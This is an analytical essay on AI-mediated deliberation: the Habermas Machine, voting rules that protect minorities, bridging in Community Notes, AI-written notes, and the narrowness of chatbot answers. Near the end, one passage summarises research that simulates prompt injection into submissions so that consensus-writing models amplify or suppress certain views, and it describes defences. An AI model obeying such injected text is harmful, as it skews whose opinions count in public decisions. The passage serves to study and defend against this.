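These figures are only a rough guide, because the position scores correlated at 0.64 with the positions that people had stated in the survey and so account for about 41 per cent of the variation in them. The weight also ignores everything in a text except its position on the yes–no line, so it leaves out people's reasons. An opponent of closure who worries about the clinic can have the same score as one who worries about the shops. Both would then have the same weight in a draft that mentions only the shops, even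 though it omits the concern about the clinic.

A vague statement can also appear to give weight to the minority. In the example, a statement that takes no position would probably fall near the middle, at 0.55, and the formula would give the minority a weight of 0.5. Any revision that softens the text moves it towards the middle and so raises the minority's measured weight. Participants preferred the revised statements, which suggests that they weren't merely vague. But the outsiders who judged statements for informativeness and minority views saw only first drafts, so no independent rater checked whether the extra 0.07 came from arguments or from hedging. As Chooi and colleagues point out, minorities can have influence on average without having it in every group.

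Meanwhile, people's opinions moved towards the majority view. Members disagreed at first in 803 of the 1,047 rounds in the main experiments. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, depending on the set of groups, and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. The gap isn't large, but random changes of mind would have made the minority grow more often, because a majority has more members to lose. The paper describes the statements as avoiding a "tyranny of the majority". That fairly describes the text, but the town's patients could see their objection respectfully included in the final statement and still have fewer neighbours who shared it by the end of the evening.

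### Separate groups moving the same way

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. To test the machine on a more representative public, the researchers and the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. These participants met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Unlike members of a real assembly, they did not hear from experts. Endorsement was about as high as before, and group agreement rose again.

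All the groups discussed the same nine questions, which made it possible to see whether separate groups drifted in the same direction. On five questions there was some evidence that they did:

| Position | Agreed before (%) | Agreed after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60 | 75 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39 | 51 |
| Encourage national pride | 42 | 57 |
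| Raise the minimum wage | 77 | 85 |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75 | 80 |

The shifts on prisons and asylum were statistically strong, and the other three were marginal. Views on Brexit didn't move. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but the rise could be due to chance.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that participants in three large deliberative polls mostly changed places relative to one another instead of all shifting together. In the AI-mediated assembly, by contrast, dozens of groups moved the same way, with no contact with each other and no new information from experts. They had in common the population they came from, the experience of answering the same questions twice, and the model that wrote their statements. If the shift came from the population, perhaps because good arguments that a few people in every group already knew reached the rest,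 it would be close to what Habermas hoped for. If it came from the model, then the model was steering public opinion, and at national scale it would steer everyone in the same direction.

Tessler and colleagues say the model did not cause the groups' movement towards agreeing. For each group and question, they calculated the share of statements that leaned further towards "agree" than the group's median opinion, and tested whether groups with a higher share moved further towards agreeing. The association was positive but not statistically significant (*b* = 0.11, *P* = 0.152).

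That is weaker support than the article's summary implies by stating that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI". The estimate and its test statistic imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.26, so the data are compatible with no effect. If both quantities run from 0 to 1, as the description suggests, the data are also compatible with the share of people moving towards "agree" being 26 percentage points higher in a group whose statements all leaned that way than in a group where none did. For comparison, the shifts on prisons and asylum were 15 and 12 points.

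More fundamentally, the test relies on differences between groups. A model that slanted its statements on prisons equally for every group would produce the common shift and leave no differences between groups to compare. Differences between questions would remain, but nine questions are too few to reveal much. The test also uses the same yes–no scale as the minority weights, so it can't detect a draft that takes a central position but gives one side the better arguments.

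Some evidence suggests that political bias in the model did not cause the shifts in opinion. The shifts don't follow one party line, and a model with a left-wing slant would be unlikely to increase support for national pride or let opposition to free childcare grow. An experiment could test this better than the regression can. Researchers could randomly assign groups to human mediators, to the machine, or to versions of the machine built on models with opposite political leanings, and give them all the same questions. If opinion on prisons moved by 15 points whoever wrote the statement, the model's bias would not explain the shift.

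### Objections to the design

Several critics think the machine would be a poor kind of democracy even if all its reported results are correct. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that it treats agreement as a necessary outcome, and that this is a misreading of Habermas, after whom it is named. On this reading, Habermas valued a willingness to seek agreement because the alternative is trying to impose one's will, but he considered actual consensus "unattainable" and every decision open to challenge. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions the nature of the agreement that such a system generates.

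The follow-up by Tessler and colleagues outlines an answer, although they first presented it in April 2025, before either critique came out. They define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it. A group statement could therefore record both agreement and disagreement among members, and serve as an agenda for their next discussion. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* likewise notes that a different prompt could make the machine highlight disagreement.

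Both sides have a point. The text can record a disagreement, but the procedure cannot conclude that there is no common ground, because an election among 16 drafts has a winner even if everyone dislikes all 16. The selection also rewards an honest account of a dispute only if the members want one. The *Science* article's definition of common ground is also an odd fit with its results. If common ground only requires acceptance, people can reach it without changing their minds, as the cyclist and the shopkeeper did when they endorsed the same trial. The convergence of opinion that the article presents as a success is then a side effect. It may be welcome in a bitterly divided town, but not where a council wants to know what residents think.

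A second criticism is that the participants are isolated from one another. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra describes people in separate pods who speak only to the machine, and denies that this counts as deliberation. Sætra argues that people find out what others value by disagreeing with them in person, and that the experiments never measured whether participants came to respect or trust one another. Palomo Hernández adds that people have no occasion to defend their opinions to their peers, and that having individuals write in private leaves out the organisations that normally connect citizens to politics. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) criticises the wider hope that technology will repair democratic deliberation.

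The follow-up paper accepts that trust, empathy and reciprocity may be missing, and that a policy agreed without them could be harder to carry out, but it argues that privacy frees people from the pressure to say what others want to hear. In surveys after the sessions, participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt one. This partly answers Sætra's objection, though people can learn what their opponents think without liking them any more. Whether that matters depends on the case. Two companies settling the wording of a contract may not need to like each other, but it may matter more for the town's cyclists and shopkeepers, who will meet on the high street every week.

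Palomo Hernández also objects to how the researchers chose the topics. They wrote 175 questions, had an LLM generate 10,000 more in the same style, and removed those likely to provoke offensive comments, which left about 5,500. A model and its designers therefore decided both the topics for debate and the wording of the questions. One of the original questions asked about "further" increasing taxes on corporations, which implies that taxes have already gone up. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that this was a feature of the experiments, not of the machine, which will work on any question a group brings to it. But a council that writes its own question has the same power over the wording.

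Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, worries that the consensus found by Polis (also called Pol.is) can be empty, and mentions the Habermas Machine only as something similar. The article quotes the leader of a Dutch civic association that tried Polis once and gave it up because the statements the software had labelled as consensus had no substantive connection with one another. Connor expects LLMs to make this worse by producing generic statements that almost anyone could accept, an "illusion of consensus". The Dutch complaint applies less to the Habermas Machine, because its participants read, criticise and vote on a whole text. The charge of blandness is harder to dismiss, because although the machine's researchers found its statements informative in groups of five, they warn in a follow-up that seeking endorsement from much larger groups could produce short texts with very little content.

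Finally, people may trust the algorithm too much. Participants knew that it wrote the statements, and outside raters thought its drafts seemed less like one person's opinion than human-written drafts did. Sætra suspects that readers who believe a text is neutral will examine it less closely, and wants to know whether they would judge the same statement differently if they thought a person had written it. Researchers could test this without a new system by showing the same draft to two sets of groups, telling one that a person wrote it and the other that an algorithm did, and comparing their critiques as well as their ratings.

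### Later trials, and what a council would need

Several later experiments have tested other kinds of AI mediator. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) added an LLM to live discussions in which three people divided money among charities. Average ratings for satisfaction were 4.5 with or without the LLM, and ratings for feeling heard were 4.4 with it and 4.5 without. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compared disputes with an AI mediator, a human mediator and no mediator, and reported results favorable to the AI, as its title indicates. However, an LLM always played the buyer and only the seller was a person, so the experiment can't show how two people reach agreement. The follow-up by Tessler and colleagues cites a 2023 study in which participants on Stanford's deliberation platform rated discussions with an automated moderator as highly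 as those with a human one. That moderator managed the conversation but did not write a joint text.

Habermolt, the closest system to the Habermas Machine in public use, relies on AI delegates to get around a limit its designers see in the original. The Habermas Machine can process thousands of opinions, but every participant still has to write, read and come back, so *Habermolt* describes engagement as "bounded by human attention". At 15 minutes per person, 1,000 residents would spend 250 hours on one statement. Delegates save that time by skipping the step in which people think about a text and object to it, but that step is what improved the text in the experiments.

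None of these trials repeats the original experiments with a current model and a decision at stake, and Tessler and colleagues list the problems such a trial would face. Participants in the original experiments had no reason to lie. In the town, a shopkeeper who could live with weekend closure might write that any closure would bankrupt her, to pull the drafts her way, and the reward model would predict her rankings as if this were true. Because the system combines rankings, sounding desperate wouldn't give her extra votes, but it could change which drafts the system writes and how it predicts she would rank them. Tessler and colleagues say that people might learn to manipulate the outcome after repeated use, and call for research on how to detect it.

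A new trial should also measure more than endorsement. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, counts the Habermas Machine among the systems whose output is given more weight than the evidence supports, and describes a test that could help, the Deliberative Reason Index. People rate a list of considerations, such as "the ring road is already full", and rank the policy options, both before and after they deliberate. For each pair of people, one correlation shows how similar their ratings are and another how similar their rankings are. The index is

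1 − 2 × (the average gap between the two correlations)

A cyclist and a shopkeeper whose ratings correlate at −0.7 and whose rankings also correlate at −0.7 have an index of 1. They disagree about nearly everything, but their disagreement makes sense because different reasons lead them to different choices. A pair with correlations of 0.6 and 0.2 has a gap of 0.4 and an index of 0.2. Suppose a cleverly worded statement brought the first pair's rankings together while they still disagreed about every consideration. Group agreement would rise and the index would fall, so researchers could use the index to tell an attractive phrase from a shared understanding. Flechtner applies the index to discussions between LLM agents, and earlier researchers have used it in 19 human deliberations, so it would be ready to use with the Habermas Machine.

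The council could design the process to guard against some of these problems. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes that every draft include a line naming the group's unresolved conflicts of value, and that members be able to challenge any clause that misrepresents them. To find out whether a resident's letter influenced a clause, the software would remove the letter, write the clause again and compare the two versions. Each member would have 3 + 2(1 − *p*) challenges per round, where *p* is the share of participants in her camp, so each of the thirty patients would get nearly five, and each member of a camp with half the town would get four. The proposal still needs testing, and checking one clause against 1,000 letters would take many rewrites.

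Allowing the process to end without agreement would cost much less. Before the first draft, the council could announce how much endorsement a statement needs, both overall and among the residents who began on the losing side. If no draft reached that level after the critiques, the council would publish the best one with the objections and report that the town had not agreed.

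## Choosing among draft statements so that minorities keep a say

To choose the best draft, the council needs a rule for counting preferences. An LLM can write as many drafts as the council wants, and thousands of drafts will probably include one that suits each camp in the town, so the rule can determine whose view wins.

### How a slight majority can elect an insult

The Habermas Machine writes statements that participants preferred to those of human mediators. It chooses among its drafts with the Schulze method, which picks any draft that beats all the others head-to-head. Sometimes no draft beats all the others. For example, suppose 38 of 100 residents rank three drafts A, B, C, another 30 rank them B, C, A, and the other 32 rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 68 to 32, and C beats A by 62 to 38.

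The Schulze method breaks the circle by comparing chains of victories, where each chain is as strong as its narrowest victory. A beats B and B beats C, which gives A a chain to C with a strength of 68, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 62. A's chain to B is also stronger than B's chain to A, by 70 to 62, so A wins.

An LLM may write the same compromise a dozen times in slightly different words. If residents each voted for one favourite, supporters of the compromise would split their votes among the dozen versions and could lose to a draft that most of the town dislikes. The Schulze method avoids this because it is "clone-proof", meaning that extra copies of a draft don't change which text wins.

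Chooi and colleagues show how choosing a statement by majority preference can harm a minority. In their example, an LLM writes 99 neutral drafts and one that insults a minority. Voters see the neutral drafts as interchangeable, and a slight majority prefers the insulting one. If 60 of 100 residents prefer it, it beats each neutral draft by 60 to 40 and wins. Having 99 neutral drafts instead of one makes no difference. The result would be the same at 51 to 49, even if the 51 barely cared and the 49 were appalled, because rankings don't record how strongly people feel.

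### A veto in proportion to numbers

Chooi and colleagues would instead choose from the proportional veto core, an idea that Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It lets a group with 30 per cent of the voters rule out any draft that all its members rank below the same set of alternatives, provided that the set contains more than 70 per cent of the drafts. In general, a coalition *T* among *n* voters blocks a draft if every member prefers all the drafts in some set *S* to it, and

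*μ*(*S*) > 1 − |*T*|/*n*

Here *μ*(*S*) is the share of all drafts that are in *S*, which is also the chance that the LLM's next draft will be in *S*. The core is the set of drafts that no coalition blocks.

The 40 residents who prefer the neutral drafts can block the insult, because those drafts have a combined share of 0.99, which is greater than 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. The other 60 can't block a neutral draft, because the only draft they prefer is the insult, which has a share of 0.01, and they would need more than 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

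Two objectors would have been enough, since 0.99 is greater than 0.98. This strongly protects against insults, but it also makes unusual compromises easy to block, because the formula treats a rare insult and a rare good idea the same way. Suppose only one draft in 100 keeps a route open for patients who drive to the clinic. Two shopkeepers who rank it last can block it even if the other 98 people rank it first.

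The veto also gives small minorities little power. The town's thirty patients are 3 per cent of the 1,000 residents, so they can rule out a draft only if they prefer more than 97 per cent of the drafts to it. If 80 per cent of the drafts ignore the clinic, and the patients dislike all of those equally, they can't block any of them. The veto protects the patients from a text that singles them out for harm, but it can't ensure that the text mentions the clinic.

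The result therefore depends on which drafts the LLM tends to write. If half of them had been insults, the 40 objectors would have been powerless, because 0.50 is less than 0.60. Chooi and colleagues say that the mix of drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters, and suggest ways to get one. A council could use a model that has had only pretraining, since such models seem more politically moderate than finished chatbots. Or it could pick residents at random and have the LLM write a draft from each one's point of view. About 3 per cent of the drafts would then come from the patients, in line with their share of the vote.

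### Asking people for their least favourite draft

Chooi and colleagues also give a simple procedure for finding a draft in the core, or close to it:

1. The LLM writes a batch of drafts.
2. The organiser picks a voter at random and asks which remaining draft she likes least.
3. The organiser removes that draft and returns to step 2 until one draft is left.

Because the procedure samples both drafts and voters, its guarantee needs a margin of error, *ε*. A coalition now has to prefer a share of drafts greater than 1 − |*T*|/*n* + *ε*, which makes blocking slightly harder. The procedure needs on the order of 1/*ε*² drafts and questions, apart from a logarithmic factor, no matter how many voters there are.

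For a margin of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula still requires about 10,800 drafts and almost as many questions. Halving the margin raises the number of drafts to about 48,000. Most of the work goes into recognising a suitable draft, since at a margin of 0.1 a batch of only 30 has a 95 per cent chance of containing one. Telling a draft that just qualifies from one that just fails is like telling a fair coin from a slightly biased one, which takes many tosses. Chooi and colleagues prove that no other procedure can do substantially better in the worst case.

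Nobody will read 10,800 drafts to find the worst. The organiser could break each question into comparisons between two drafts, but there would be about 58 million of them. A council would have to let a model predict the answers and accept its errors, or use a smaller sample and lose the guarantee.

In simulations, some voting rules worked well with small samples. For each of six political topics, Chooi and colleagues had an LLM play 100 voters with different personas, each of whom wrote a statement and ranked all 100. They then gave each voting rule only 20 voters and 20 statements. They scored the winning statement by the smallest margin that would put it in the core for all 100 voters. Lower scores are better. On abortion, a veto rule averaged 0.0008 and the Schulze method 0.0108. Choosing the statement with the most first choices averaged 0.0865, worse than picking a statement at random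 (0.0609).

The veto rule had an advantage because the score measures what that rule was designed to achieve. The voters were also simulated, and simulated people tend to disagree less within groups than real people do, although the rules finished in the same order on real rankings from other settings. The Schulze method's average is small in absolute terms, equivalent to ignoring about one voter in 100. The insult can win under Schulze, but these tests don't suggest that such winners are common.

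The researchers also asked an LLM to write a common-ground statement without any vote. The table gives the scores on abortion for a mixed group of voters and for a group of only conservatives.

| How the statement was chosen or written | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| LLM given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| LLM given 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
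| LLM given 20 statements and 20 voters' rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| LLM given 20 voters' personas | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

With mixed voters, the LLM did about as well as a good voting rule. With conservative voters, it usually did worse than chance, even when it was given their statements and rankings. It seems to have written for the general public instead of for the group. Abortion was the extreme case, and on most other topics the LLM still beat a random statement. But a council in a town with unusual politics has good reason to hold a vote.

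### Several statements instead of one

A council that wants to know what residents think, but doesn't yet need a decision, can ask for several conflicting statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a process for producing such a set, called a slate. For a slate of five statements, an LLM looks for one that a fifth of the participants would rate highly. The software assigns that statement to the fifth with the highest predicted ratings, sets those people aside, and repeats the search among everyone else.

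If the LLM's statements and predictions are perfect, the slate satisfies balanced justified representation. This means that *n* people can be assigned to the slate's *k* statements, with equal numbers for each (give or take one), so that no group of *n*/*k* or more people would all rate some possible statement at or above a given level while all rating their assigned statements below that level.

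With 1,000 residents and five statements, the condition protects groups of 200 or more. Suppose 300 residents would all say that the same statement captures their view "excellently". If 200 of them were left with statements they rate lower, they would have a valid complaint, so at least 101 must be represented excellently. Requiring each statement to represent the same number of residents stops the slate from exaggerating small camps. Without that requirement, a slate with one statement for closure and one against would be acceptable even if nine in ten residents were on the same side.

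Fish and colleagues tried the process on abortion policy. A sample of 100 US residents described their views at length, and GPT-4o helped turn these into five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements from 0 to 6, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the total rating. Eighty-four of the 100 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two levels.

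The process's advantage over a simpler method is less striking. When the researchers just gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked for five statements, 78 people chose one of the top two levels, six fewer than with the process. The simpler slate came closer to breaking the condition. Nine people shared a complaint against it, compared with five for the other slate, though a valid complaint needs 20. The process's guarantee may matter more than the six additional satisfied people.

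The guarantee weakens when the LLM makes mistakes. In the trial, its predicted ratings were off by 0.93 levels on average. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) calculate the effect of such errors in a sequel, also called *Generative Social Choice*. If every prediction is within one level of the truth and the LLM makes no other mistakes, a group that could have had an "excellent" statement (level 5) is guaranteed only a statement that captures its view "well" (level 3).

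The sequel also replaces the fixed number of statements with a word budget, which helps the thirty patients. If every statement counted equally, a group of thirty would have no guarantee unless the slate had at least 34 statements. With a budget of 500 words for 1,000 residents, each resident's share is half a word. "Keep the street open to patients driving to the clinic" has ten words, so it needs 20 supporters, and the patients have 30.

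Boehmer and colleagues tested this version on drug reviews and on comments from 41 people in a consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. In Bowling Green the average rating was 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 when GPT-4o wrote the slate from a single prompt. GPT-4o also supplied the ratings, so the test doesn't show that the participants would have felt better represented.

### Approval from both sides

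Bridging is a rule that favors statements approved by groups that usually disagree. Polis, a platform that groups people in a town by how they vote on one another's statements, uses this rule to rank those statements. It estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares.

Suppose the town has camps of 800 and 200. One statement has the support of 90 per cent of the larger camp and 20 per cent of the smaller, or 760 residents in all. Another has 65 and 60 per cent, or 640 residents. The first statement wins a simple count, but bridging multiplies the two camps' levels of support, so the first scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the second 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39. This gives the smaller camp a good deal of influence, but it doesn't help the thirty patients if they are scattered across both camps, since Polis can protect only the groups that its software finds. Chooi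 and colleagues therefore prefer the veto core, which covers every possible group.

The largest test of bridging is Community Notes, on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Nobody tells the system which side a rater is on. It works this out from past ratings, by fitting a model that predicts each rating as

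*μ* + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note)

The terms are the overall average, the rater's leniency, the note's helpfulness, *i*(note), and the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's. X publishes a note if *i*(note) is at least 0.40 and the note passes further checks. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that the fitting procedure penalises the helpfulness term five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms. The model therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoint where it can, and only the remainder to the note's helpfulness.

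Suppose 85 raters have viewpoint +1 and 15 have viewpoint −1, all are of average leniency, and the overall average is 0.5. The 85 all rate a note helpful and the 15 all rate it unhelpful. Ignoring the penalties, a note viewpoint of 0.5 fits these ratings exactly, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The note's helpfulness is therefore 0, and X doesn't publish it. If 90 per cent of each side had rated it helpful, its viewpoint would be 0 and its helpfulness 0.40, just enough for X to publish it.

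Until February 2022 the system published any note that at least 84 per cent of raters found helpful, so the one-sided note would have appeared. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the months before and after the rule changed. A score for how cleanly the contributors divided into two opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65, while the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32 to 39 per cent. The contributors seem to have become harsher but less partisan. Independent evaluators also rated the later notes higher, but with only 160 notes the difference could be due to chance. X grew and changed in other ways over the same months, so the new rule may not explain all of these differences.

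### What bridging leaves out

A rule like this may favour statements that few people dispute. In the town, "publish the shops' takings" would probably outscore every statement about closing the street. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports this pattern after refitting the Community Notes model to 213 million ratings. X had published 27.2 per cent of notes about scams, but only 6.7 per cent of those about immigration and 6.3 per cent of those about Israel and Gaza. Some of the unpublished notes may have deserved to stay unpublished, since people argue more and check less on such topics. But readers most need reliable corrections on topics that divide opinion, and the system usually offers none on those topics.

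The model also represents only one kind of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5 per cent of those that were also the most neutral on the second kind of disagreement, but only 11.7 per cent of those that were most divisive on it. So a note that unites left and right can still go unpublished because it divides people in a way the model doesn't represent. Adding the second dimension wouldn't automatically rescue such notes, because X would publish even fewer if it required agreement on both.

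Agreement can also break down after a note is published. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between 2022 and 2024 and found that 30.2 per cent later lost their status and disappeared. The number of ratings rose sharply after a note appeared, and ratings from people whose views opposed the note author's became more negative. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear. A council can expect something similar, since the residents who read its drafts may endorse a statement that the rest of the town attacks when it is published.

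The idea is spreading to other parts of social media. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a system that replaced political posts in people's feeds with posts that had scored well with each of two groups, although the researchers didn't systematically validate the scoring.

### When AI writes the notes and people choose

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose Community Notes. The arrangement follows the division of labour set out in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025): both people and LLMs write notes, but only people's ratings decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that their own AI writer produced 41 per cent of all notes proposed in June 2026 and 52 per cent of those displayed. Of the posts with a displayed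 note, 42 per cent had notes proposed only by AI, and 30 per cent had notes proposed only by people.

An independent trial suggests that the notes are good. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. On the scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. X displayed 13 per cent of the AI's notes and 18 per cent of the human ones, partly because the AI's usually arrived later and so collected fewer ratings. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher. The AI's most distinctive fault was writing unnecessary notes, often to correct a joke.

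People still make the final decision, but they vote only on what the software submits. In the largest stream of posts it monitors, Miller and colleagues' writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts and submitted notes on 8,981 of them. Other models rejected the rest, mainly by using raters' past preferences to predict whether they would find a note helpful. This saves volunteers a lot of time, but if raters have never liked or never seen a certain kind of note, the models may reject it before it can change their minds. The Habermas Machine's predicted elections have the same weakness.

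### Strategic answers and hostile text

People can try to manipulate any of these systems by misreporting what they want. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that under any rule for picking one winner from three or more options, people can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying about their rankings, unless one person dictates the result or the rule uses chance.

Under the veto procedure, a resident can sometimes get a better result by lying, that is, by vetoing a draft other than her least favourite. Suppose drafts A, B and C remain and two residents have a veto each. The first prefers A, then B, then C, and the second prefers B, then A, then C. If both are honest, the first removes C, the second removes A, and B wins. But if the first removes B, the second will remove C, and A wins. To do this, the first resident has to know who comes next and how that person ranks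 the drafts, which is difficult when the organiser picks people at random.

Organised groups are a bigger danger than individuals acting tactically. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2025 simulation in which small coordinated groups could manipulate which Community Notes appeared. Community Notes infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, so members of such a group could in principle build up rating records that make them look like opponents. Their later agreement would then count as bridging.

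LLMs add a risk that ordinary elections don't have, called prompt injection. Someone can hide text in a submission that the model follows as an instruction instead of reading as an opinion. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* simulates such attacks on LLMs that write consensus statements, using opinions from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the UK. The attacks are meant to amplify one view, suppress others or redirect the consensus, and how well they work depends on how opinion is divided and on the rhetoric used. Models that reason before they answer are more robust. The thesis develops a defence that screens submissions for injected instructions, converts opinions into a structured form, and trains the model to resist injected instructions that get through the screening.

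Each of these defences could weaken a minority's say. A screening program may flag an honest but oddly written letter. Converting letters into structured opinions keeps hostile text away from the model that writes the statement, but if the structure records only "for" or "against", it also removes the patients' reason for objecting. The council would need to add a field for reasons to the structured record and have someone read the letters that the screening rejects.

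Fish and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't rely on the LLM. Participants vote on one another's statements alongside the LLM's slate. The council adopts the slate only if none of the participants' statements gives a large enough group a valid complaint against it. Otherwise, it runs the process again or builds a slate from the statements that people have voted on. Hidden instructions could still spoil a draft, but the council would find out from residents' votes before adopting the slate. With a word budget, the check would also cover the thirty patients if one of them submits a short enough statement and the others vote for it.

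## Measuring how narrow AI answers are

Voting rules can protect only the views that residents bring to the consultation. Many residents will already have asked a chatbot what happens when a town closes its high street to cars. If the chatbot's answers rarely mention people who have to drive to a clinic, few residents apart from the thirty patients will think of them.

Epistemic diversity is the variety of claims about the world in a set of texts or answers. Since 2025, several teams have measured it, or something close to it, in AI answers. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the teams count different things.

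### From answers to a number

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, count claims. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask a model about one topic in 200 different ways, such as "write me an essay about democracy".
2. Have an LLM split the answers into separate claims. "Closing the street cut collisions and raised rents" becomes two claims.
3. Group claims that mean the same thing. Software puts two claims together if each implies the other. "Takings rose" and "shops took more money" belong together, but "takings rose by a tenth" stays separate, because "takings rose" doesn't imply it.
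4. Calculate the Hill-Shannon diversity of the groups, a measure that ecologists use for species.

If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of all claims that fall in each group, Hill-Shannon diversity is

*D* = exp(−(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ))

A set of ten equally common claims scores 10. If one claim instead has a share of 91 per cent and the other nine have 1 per cent each, the score falls to exp(0.086 + 0.414) ≈ 1.65, because a reader would meet the same claim about nine times in ten. Scores can be compared as ratios, so a set that scores 20 is twice as varied as one that scores 10.

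The software sometimes fails to group claims that make the same point. An LLM judge judged that about 14 per cent of the claims left out of a group belonged in it. Each such mistake counts one claim as two and inflates the score. The inflation may be larger for web pages than for one model repeating itself, because their many authors word the same point differently. That would exaggerate the advantage of a web search over a chatbot.

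### Why equal samples mislead

Suppose one source draws on ten equally common claims and another on 1,000, and a researcher takes 100 claims from each. The first sample contains all ten claims and scores about 10. The second might contain 95 different claims, 90 of them once and five twice, and score 93. Because the second sample misses most of its source's claims, that source looks nine times as varied as the first when it is 100 times as varied.

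Ecologists deal with this by comparing samples that have the same coverage, which is the share of a source's whole output that belongs to groups already in the sample. A sample full of claims that appear only once probably has low coverage, since many others must be waiting to appear. For *n* claims, of which *f*₁ groups appear once and *f*₂ appear twice, the estimate is

coverage = 1 − (*f*₁/*n*) × (*n* − 1)*f*₁ / ((*n* − 1)*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)

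For the second source this gives 0.10. A single claim from the first source also covers a tenth of that source, so a fair comparison reduces the first sample to one claim, which scores 1. The ratio is now 93 to 1, close to the true ratio.

Wright and colleagues cut the samples for each topic to the lowest coverage any model reached. The web pages usually had even lower coverage, so the scores for web search are probably too low.

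### Twenty-seven models and a web search

The study tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics, of which 30 were general and 125 were people or events from 12 countries. The models' 1.7 million answers contained 70 million claims. Diversity generally rose from one version to the next in three of the four model families, but not in Alibaba's Qwen. GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 showed the largest gains over their predecessors.

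Every model still scored below a simple web search, for which the researchers typed in the topic and took up to 40 of the top pages. Search averaged 3,110 and GPT-5, the best model, averaged 2,621, so search was 18.7 per cent more diverse than GPT-5. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) mistakenly reports 18.7 per cent as how much less diverse GPT-5 was than search, when that figure is about 16 per cent.

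This comparison describes populations better than individuals, since hardly anyone asks a chatbot about the Falklands War in 200 ways or reads 40 web pages about it. Someone who reads one chatbot answer may learn as many facts as someone who reads one web page. But across a town, people who read different pages will have more to tell each other than people who read similar chatbot answers.

Retrieval, in which software finds relevant web pages and adds passages from them to the prompt, raised the average score from about 940 to 1,600. Large models scored about 186 points lower than medium-sized ones, and small models scored 219 points higher. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more and so have a narrower range of likely answers. However, the score counts false claims as well as true ones, so small models may score higher partly because they make more things up.

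Retrieval helped more on topics from the United States than on those from many other countries, probably because the researchers ran their searches from the US. Across countries, the gain had a correlation of 0.73 with the diversity of the search results.

The researchers also matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The answers reflected the English articles significantly more for five of eight countries, and the local-language articles significantly more for none. All the prompts were in English, so people who ask in their own language might get different answers. But an English speaker who asks about another country's history will mostly get the version found in English sources.

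### Different models, similar answers

Variety within one model would matter less if people used many models that gave different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do answer differently, using 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models and compared the answers' embeddings. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

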